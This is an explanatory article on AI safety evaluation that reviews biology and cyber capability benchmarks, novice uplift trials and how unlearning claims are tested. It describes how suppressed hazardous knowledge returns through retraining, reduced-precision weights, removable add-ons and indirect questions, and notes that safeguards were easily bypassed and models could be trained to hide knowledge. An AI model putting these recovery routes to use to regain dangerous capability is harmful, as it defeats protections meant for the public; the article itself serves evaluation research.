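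In biology, a model's rank on WMDP does not predict its rank on BioLP-Bench. In cybersecurity, the order is nearly reversed. Llama 4 Maverick had the best WMDP score but solved the fewest Cybench problems (7), while gpt-oss-120b had the worst WMDP score and solved the most (11). The gap on Cybench is small, so it could be partly luck. The earlier cybersecurity benchmark found a 0.99 correlation between factual and procedural scores, but its models differed widely in overall ability. These results suggest that among models closer in ability, fact scores may be of little use for predicting which one performs best in practice.

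The models also had trouble completing whole tasks. Meta had them try to break into ten practice machines and told them what kinds of weakness to look for. Whenever they failed a step, Meta gave them its result so they could continue. They completed 41 to 54% of the steps on average, but none of them took over a machine.

Meta released Code World Model because it was no more capable than models that people could already download. Meta therefore didn't treat the model's score of 78% on WMDP's biology questions as a sign of danger in itself. It did not test what a malicious user could do by retraining the model.

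### Giving novices an AI model

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some beginners an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how they do. Two studies published in February 2026 did this with many of the same models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but reached very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions for two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked on a longer coding problem, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

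Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts who could use the internet but not AI attempted four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

However, the models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them. On a written test, a novice can copy the model's answer, so much of the measured uplift may just be the model's score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the participants weren't using the models to their full capability.

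In a laboratory, a novice also has to carry out the procedure an answer describes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models. Then 77 people were assigned to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI developers' extra safety filters were switched off.

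The participants had five tasks. The three core tasks, which stood in for the work of making a virus, were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The participants had goals but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included many they didn't need. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

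Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The trial found no sign of uplift on its main measure, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

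Other measures favoured the AI group slightly. In that group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a combined analysis designed after they had seen the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The two studies measured different things, but a fourfold effect like the one found for computer tasks seems unlikely in the laboratory.

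Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Experts usually write test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognize a bad answer. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. People with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because techniques are easier to learn by watching.

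But a lack of hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation. Researchers had expected beginners to struggle to grow cells, because people usually learn this from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder.

The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. But they were beginners with both AI and biology, and they used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Current models are much stronger, so the trial is better evidence of a gap between test scores and practical help than of how much models help now.

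### When a low score rules something out

The laboratory trial also shows why developers still use fact tests. It took eight weeks and a large staff, and by the time the results came out, developers had released newer models. A program can run WMDP on every version of a model in an afternoon, and anyone can repeat the test because the questions are public. Private tests often cover only a few routes to harm, though in great detail, so a model that fails them may still be dangerous in some other way. Li and colleagues offer WMDP partly as a remedy, because it covers many topics.

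Fact tests are most useful for ruling models out. If a model needs certain knowledge to give material help, and it would show that knowledge on the test, then a low score means that it can't give the help. How strong this evidence is depends on how often a capable model would score low. By Bayes' rule, where C means that the model is capable and L means that it scored low:

P(C | L) = P(L | C) P(C) / [P(L | C) P(C) + P(L | not C) P(not C)]

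Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is capable, and 60% of incapable models score low. If only 2% of capable models score low, a low score reduces that chance to about 0.4%. If half of capable models score low because their developers have trained them to hide the knowledge, a low score reduces it only to about 8.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same score can be strong evidence about one model and very little evidence about another.

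A low score is strong evidence that a small, ordinary model lacks a dangerous capability, provided that nobody has trained it to refuse or forget and it works without outside sources. The model must also stay near chance on a version of the test that is hard to game, with varied wordings and time to think. Few current models will meet these conditions. Zephyr-7B, a small model from 2023, already scored 65.5% on WMDP's biology questions.

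Other models can score low and still help. A model may refuse to answer, and testers often mark a refusal as wrong. It may store a fact but fail to recall it, as the largest models often do. It may lack a fact but be able to use it once a search tool or a user supplies it, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. It may be good at the procedure without knowing the facts on the test. The WMDP scores in Meta's report would have been a poor basis for ranking gpt-oss-120b as the weakest of the four models at hacking.

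A developer can also lower the score without removing any of the model's knowledge. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, built an add-on that recognizes questions on chosen topics and shifts the model's internal states while it answers them. The add-on lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It didn't change the model's weights, and Turani and colleagues point out that anyone who can remove it gets the original model back. The low score is therefore meaningful for users who can reach the model only through the developer's service, but it doesn't rule out any dangerous capability for someone who holds the weights.

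## What a failed probe shows about claims that knowledge was removed

When a developer trains a model to forget something, the usual evidence of success is that the model now fails a fact probe it used to pass. How much that failure proves depends on what the developer claims. Suppose a model had learned that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*, and its developer then trained it to forget him. The developer could make four claims, each needing stronger evidence than the one before.

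| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer answers this wording | It fails on "Who wrote *The Shining*?" | A failed probe that the model passed before the change |
| It can't reach the fact by other routes | It also fails when asked who wrote the book about Jack Torrance | Reworded, reversed and chained questions, with many answers to each |
| The fact doesn't return after modest retraining | It still fails after someone has trained it further | The same tests after retraining, compared with a model that never had the fact |
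| The related ability is gone | It can't plot a convincing King story, even with one of his novels in the prompt | Tests of the task itself, with the facts supplied |

A single failed probe supports only the claim in the top row. Large models often store facts that they fail to recall, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a fact is absent, even in an unaltered model. The evidence is weaker still after unlearning, because the developer has usually trained the model on sentences or questions much like those in the test.

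### What the methods try to remove

Most unlearning methods start from a list of texts or questions that the model should forget. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to make the listed answers less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes them less probable, but it changes the weights less as an answer's probability falls further below its probability in the original model. RMU steers the model's internal states towards a random pattern whenever the model processes text on the unwanted subject.

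Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, wanted to remove a whole person or event instead of a list of sentences. They define a concept as the set of all triples that have the target as subject or object. The model passes if its replies never complete one of these triples, unless the prompt already states it. If the target is Harry Potter and the model answers "Who defeated Voldemort?" with his name, it fails, because the question and answer together state (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort).

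Nobody can try every prompt, so Yamashita and colleagues check two kinds: texts about the target with his name blanked out, and cloze sentences with his attributes blanked out.

This definition is stricter than it looks. Removing every triple that names Harry Potter would also break every chain of facts that leads from him to something else, because each chain starts with such a triple. But the definition covers only knowledge in triple form, so a model could meet it and keep every skill it had. Yamashita and colleagues leave procedural knowledge to future work.

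### Asking by another route

The simplest other way to test for a fact is to reverse the question. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) used only direct questions to make models forget facts from Wikidata, then tested them with direct, reworded, reversed and chained questions. Their score is one minus the share of the reference answer that the model reproduces, so 1 means complete forgetting.

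With NPO, Llama 3 8B scored 0.64 on direct questions and 0.60 on reworded ones, but only 0.21 on reversed ones, where higher scores mean more forgetting. The unaltered model already scored 0.10 on reversed questions, so NPO left most of what the model could recall in that direction intact. Mistral 7B forgot more in both directions, scoring 0.99 on direct questions and 0.73 on reversed ones.

A method can get a perfect score without changing the model's weights. In-context unlearning, which only adds instructions to the prompt, scored 1.00 on the direct questions with Llama 3 8B. The model refused to answer about 72% of the time, and it reproduced only 27% of the reference text for facts it was supposed to keep, down from 73%.

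In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) build their questions from what the model knew before unlearning. They ask the original model about a person such as King, turn its replies into triples, and ask about each new person or thing they mention. The number of new entries shrinks by a fixed factor at each step, b_i = b₀αⁱ, which keeps the collection manageable. With α = 0.8, the collection for a famous person had about 58 entries after one step and 141 after three. They follow paths through the collection to write questions of one, two or three hops.

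Twelve unlearning methods were applied to Llama 3.1 8B, and each resulting model was tested. The last row of the table gives the average accuracy after unlearning as a fraction of the original accuracy.

| | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| Average after unlearning | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| Share of the original accuracy that remains | 20% | 28% | 40% |

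More answers survived as the chain got longer. Using another name for the linking entity raised the two-hop figure by another 2.4 points, while asking the model to work step by step made almost no difference.

This is surprising, because unaltered models can often recall two facts separately but not combine them. Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the middle layers, where the model retrieves King's name when asked directly. For the question about Jack Torrance, the model seems to identify *The Shining* in layers 1 to 11 and King in layers 12 to 32, so part of the second lookup may escape the disruption. The model may also link Torrance directly to King, without using the book. Which explanation is right hardly matters for a removal claim, because the model still outputs King's name.

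### Inferring a fact from its neighbours

Even if a model never outputs a fact again, someone may be able to infer it from the model's other outputs. A model trained to forget that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still generate the statements that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measures this risk by treating a model's knowledge as a graph in which each triple has a confidence level.

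They ask the model whether a triple is true and compute the entropy of its answer from the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "unknown":

H = -Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it is evenly split between two answers. A triple enters the graph if the model answers yes and H is no more than 1. For each target fact, Wei and colleagues collect the triples that link its subject to its object in up to three steps. A stronger language model then rates how well the target follows from these triples, on a scale from 0 to 5. The unlearning score is the average relative fall in this rating, so a fall from 4 to 1 counts as 0.75.

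One fact targeted for unlearning was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. Unlearning raised the entropy of this triple from 0.25 to 1.13, which removed it from the graph. The graph still contained two related triples, which state that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.51) and that this company owns Brookfield Place (0.44). The judge could still infer the target fact from them.

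Wei and colleagues tested five unlearning methods, each in several versions, on 200 facts per model. Counting related facts lowered the unlearning score by at least 20% in most cases and by more than 30% in over half. In one test of Llama 3 8B, NPO's score fell from 0.69 to 0.59.

Some of these percentages are misleading because many methods had achieved very little to begin with. One fall of 108% was from 0.037 to -0.003. The test also measures what a clever reader could work out rather than what the model would say. The inference about Brookfield Place is only a good guess, since a firm can be known for its work with a property company without having designed every building that company owns. Still, the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students on a sample of 50 targets, and a good guess may do enough harm if the worry is that a determined person could piece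 together a secret.

### Direct and indirect questions can disagree both ways

It would be convenient if indirect questions were always the stricter test. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, found that they are not. They compared direct questions with six indirect forms, using three models and six unlearning methods. Their measure, forget quality, takes account of how well the model did beforehand:

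forget quality = 1 - (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before unlearning)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 18%, forget quality is 0.8, reported as 80. A value of 0 means that unlearning had no effect, and a negative value means that accuracy rose.

The table shows results for Qwen3-14B on three of the indirect forms, using facts from Wikidata. A chained question might ask on which continent someone held citizenship, without naming the country. An elimination question gives several possibilities and rules out all but one. In the last form, the model must reason from a false consequence back to a false premise. For example, if every French citizen is a citizen of a European country and Ann is not a citizen of one, then Ann is not a French citizen. PALU acts mainly on the first tokens of an answer. The task-vector method subtracts from the weights the change that training on the unwanted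 facts would make.

| Method | Direct | Chained | Elimination | Back from a false consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALU | 80.4 | 67.4 | 79.8 | -0.9 |
| Task vector | 60.9 | 70.5 | 25.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.3 | 24.1 | 7.4 | 84.0 |
| NPO | 28.4 | 25.3 | 4.7 | 51.9 |
| RMU | 17.7 | 21.5 | 14.3 | 31.1 |

PALU looks like the best method by far on direct questions, but it had no effect on the last form. Gradient ascent caused weak forgetting on direct questions and strong forgetting on the last form. Across all three models, chained questions showed more forgetting than direct ones in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and method.

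An indirect question can show more forgetting because the model must look up two facts and connect them. It fails if unlearning has damaged either lookup or the ability to connect the facts, so the failure may have little to do with the target fact. A tester should therefore use several forms of question, and treat the fact as reachable if the model gives it more often than chance on any of them.

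Guessing is a problem here. One fact in the test is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. A model that has completely lost this fact could still answer "Europe" when asked for the continent, since the name sounds French and there are few continents to choose from. Dividing by the earlier accuracy doesn't correct for such guesses. It would be fairer to compare with a model that never learned the fact, but training one takes far more compute.

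Other results probably reflect how models handle the form of a question. One method had a forget quality of -54.8 on Llama 3.1 8B for questions that asked the model to apply a general rule to a particular case. This means accuracy rose by more than half after unlearning, so the original model must have got fewer than 65% of these questions right. Unlearning can't have added the missing facts, so it more likely changed how the model responded to this kind of question.

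Qian and colleagues also tried to restore forgotten answers without giving the model new information. Storing the weights at lower precision, which people often do to save memory, restored 80% of the direct answers and 84% of the indirect ones that gradient ascent had suppressed in Qwen3-14B. For PALU on Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 4% and 13%. A developer who tests only the full-precision model may miss answers that return in the compressed copies people run.

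### The cost of cutting every route

If someone could infer the target fact from related facts, a developer could remove those as well. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, using facts from the Harry Potter books with Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. In one of their examples, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from Arthur being the father of both.

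They compared three approaches: removing only the target facts, removing all the supporting facts they could find as well, and removing only enough supporting facts to break each path. For the last approach they use a minimum cut, the set C of facts that breaks every path at the lowest total cost:

C* = argmin Σ u(t), summed over the facts t in C

The penalty u(t) for forgetting a fact is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to remove facts in which the model has less confidence. In the Weasley example, the model only needs to forget that Arthur is Ron's father and can keep the fact that he is Ginny's father.

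The table shows results for Gemma 4 31B after unlearning with a version of NPO that also trains on material the model should keep. The path score measures how far unlearning weakened the supporting paths, and 1 is best. The last column gives the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Path score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.387 | 92.6% |
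| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| Targets and a minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% |

Using plain gradient ascent to remove all the supporting facts gave the Gemma model a perfect path score of 1.000, but it also changed every nearby answer and reduced the model's score on a separate reasoning test from 81% to zero. Wang and colleagues count a path as broken if the model gets any fact on it wrong, so a model that no longer works would pass. An ordinary fact probe has the same flaw, so a claim that knowledge was removed also needs evidence that the model still works.

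The minimum cut protects only against paths that the search has found. The search found at least one path for 93% of the targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen, but it missed some paths that appeared in a reference graph built from the books. The search also worked less well with more targets. On Qwen, the average path score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

### Facts that return after retraining

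Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, so a removal claim about a downloadable model has to survive some retraining. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has truly removed this fact, the final weights should be no different from what they would have been if the right answer were 1949, apart from random variation. In symbols,

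I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute how much information about a fact remains in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly. They retrain the model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget and test it on the others. The two groups must be independent, so that learning the date of one event doesn't help the model work out the date of another. If the retrained model then answers far more questions about the other facts correctly than it would by guessing, those answers must have been in the weights before the retraining.

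They compare the result with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model) / (accuracy of the original model)

For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every tested method that left the model's other knowledge mostly intact. These methods had hidden most of the facts without removing them. The recovery rate includes correct guesses, since a model that knew nothing would still get 25% right on a test with four options. If the original model scored 60%, the recovery rate after perfect removal would be 25/60, or 42%, which is still far below 88%.

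Deeb and Roger also warn that facts added in a later round of training may be easier to remove than facts from the original training. In some popular tests, researchers teach a model about invented authors and then make it forget them. Using invented facts lets the researchers know exactly where the model learned them, but a method that removes them may not work on real ones.

Later researchers have mostly confirmed the problem. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), neither the new method nor the older ones it was compared with withstood retraining, and a short retraining run restored nearly all of the score on WMDP's biology questions. A company that keeps control of its model can at least reapply the new method cheaply. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that forgotten content can return even when the new training data is harmless and doesn't contain it, so a company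 could accidentally undo its own unlearning in a routine update.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation. A model's internal states vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Existing methods mostly change the states along the few dominant directions, and retraining quickly reverses those changes. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction k is approximately

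1 - exp(-c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. If the exponent is -3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining reverses only 3%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method that focuses on the minor directions and tested it with Deeb and Roger's approach on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 57.6%.

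| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Best version of the new method | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The RMU model regained 91% of the original model's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, while the model unlearned with the new method regained only 20%. The new method also barely affected general knowledge, lowering the score on a broad test from 65.1% to 64.7%. The two methods' scores differed by less than three points immediately after unlearning, so a fact probe given only then would have made them look almost equal.

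*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) also reports progress, and it compares the unlearned model with one trained without the unwanted data, which is the comparison a removal claim needs. It measures how short a piece of an answer can be and still make the model produce the rest. With a new way of updating the weights, a model trained to forget the data through NPO stayed close to the comparison model throughout retraining.

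A 2024 finding that removed facts come back easily doesn't show that every current removal method fails. But if one kind of retraining fails to recover a fact, that doesn't prove the fact is absent, because a stronger or different attempt might recover it. Researchers have to report how much retraining they tried without recovering the fact.

### Facts the model never learned

Data filtering avoids these difficulties by leaving the unwanted material out of the training data. The claim is then that the model never had the knowledge, which makes a filtered model a useful example of real absence.

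O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their filter first looks for words that often occur in documents about hazardous biology. The strictest version removes every document with at least two of these words, about 8% of the main training text. In a gentler version, a small classifier checks some of the flagged documents and keeps the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

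The filtered models scored at chance on the cloze version of WMDP's biology questions. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't change their scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal states when it processes unwanted material. Further training restores suppressed knowledge more easily than it adds knowledge the model never learned.

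O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount of training. Their models were also small and had less knowledge than other models of their size, so a larger model might learn more from whatever the filter missed. It might also infer some facts from hints, as GPT-3.5 inferred that "City 50337" was Paris.

### The skill of using what is missing

O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the summary and trivial with it. The filtered models did much better when the prompt included the summary, and they then answered well, as the ordinary model did.

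Filtering had removed facts but not the skill of finding a fact in a text and applying it to a question. Unlearning usually preserves this skill too, because developers design it to. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B scored 56.7% on a reasoning test before unlearning and between 55.3% and 57.2% after unlearning with each of the 20 versions they tried.

Circuit breaking prevented models from using the summaries, but no defence held when the researchers combined retraining with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues add that the model may give a malicious user little extra help with a supplied text, because someone who can find the text can also read it. Their point is fair for a single fact in a summary but less reassuring for a long project, where the reader also has to decide which of many facts applies and what to do when a step fails.

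The questions about summaries don't test that kind of ability, because they were designed to be easy for non-experts. To find out whether an ability is gone, a tester would have to ask the model both to state facts and to apply them, with and without the relevant text in the prompt. Suppose a developer has removed a model's knowledge of yeast. The tester asks what yeast does in dough and why a particular loaf came out flat. If the model fails both questions without a page about yeast and passes both with it, it lacked only the facts. If it has the page and can explain what yeast does but still can't diagnose the loaf, it also lacks some procedural or conditional knowledge.

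None of these unlearning studies ran such a test. Qian and colleagues restrict their benchmark to explicit facts. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from WMDP because their method requires facts that don't help to answer one another, and a single skill helps with many questions. This makes their test of facts cleaner, but it means they can't measure whether a skill has survived.

Skills may also be harder to filter out than facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness. If so, filtering may work for a specialized laboratory technique, but it probably works less well for general troubleshooting, which a model can learn from documents about cars, computers and bread.

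### When a fact probe is the right test

Many removal claims are much narrower than this. Suppose a woman asks a company to stop its chatbot from giving out her home address. No skill depends on the address, and nobody outside the company can retrain the model. She needs to know whether people who use the chatbot will get the address from it. In their own comparison of tests, Deeb and Roger use direct prompting as the measure for ordinary use, where the danger is that the model reveals something by accident.

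To build the probe well, the company should first confirm that the original model gave the address. It should then ask for the address in several wordings and with other forms of her name, ask who lives there, and ask where her husband or the person who holds her job lives. It should test the version of the model that people use, and repeat the test after each update in case routine training has restored the address.

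The number of answers also matters. If the true chance of a leak is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 - p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. A thousand answers without a leak show, with 95% confidence, that the model gives out the address less than 0.3% of the time on questions like those in the test. That may be good enough for a private person whom few users ask about, but for a celebrity who comes up in 100,000 conversations, it would still allow up to 300 leaks.

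Simple probes are also useful for choosing between unlearning methods. Shah and colleagues' removal scores ranked the 12 methods in nearly the same order as an older test, with a rank correlation of 0.87. A developer who only wants the best available method could probably rely on the older test, even though it would overstate how much that method removes.

Indirect questions matter more for some details than for others. A model can't work out a woman's house number from her job and her friends, so if the probes fail in both directions, there are few other questions to try. But it may be able to work out her employer from her colleagues, her office and her professional awards. Dahal and colleagues expect most deletion requests to involve details that are linked to other facts in this way, even for people who are not well known.
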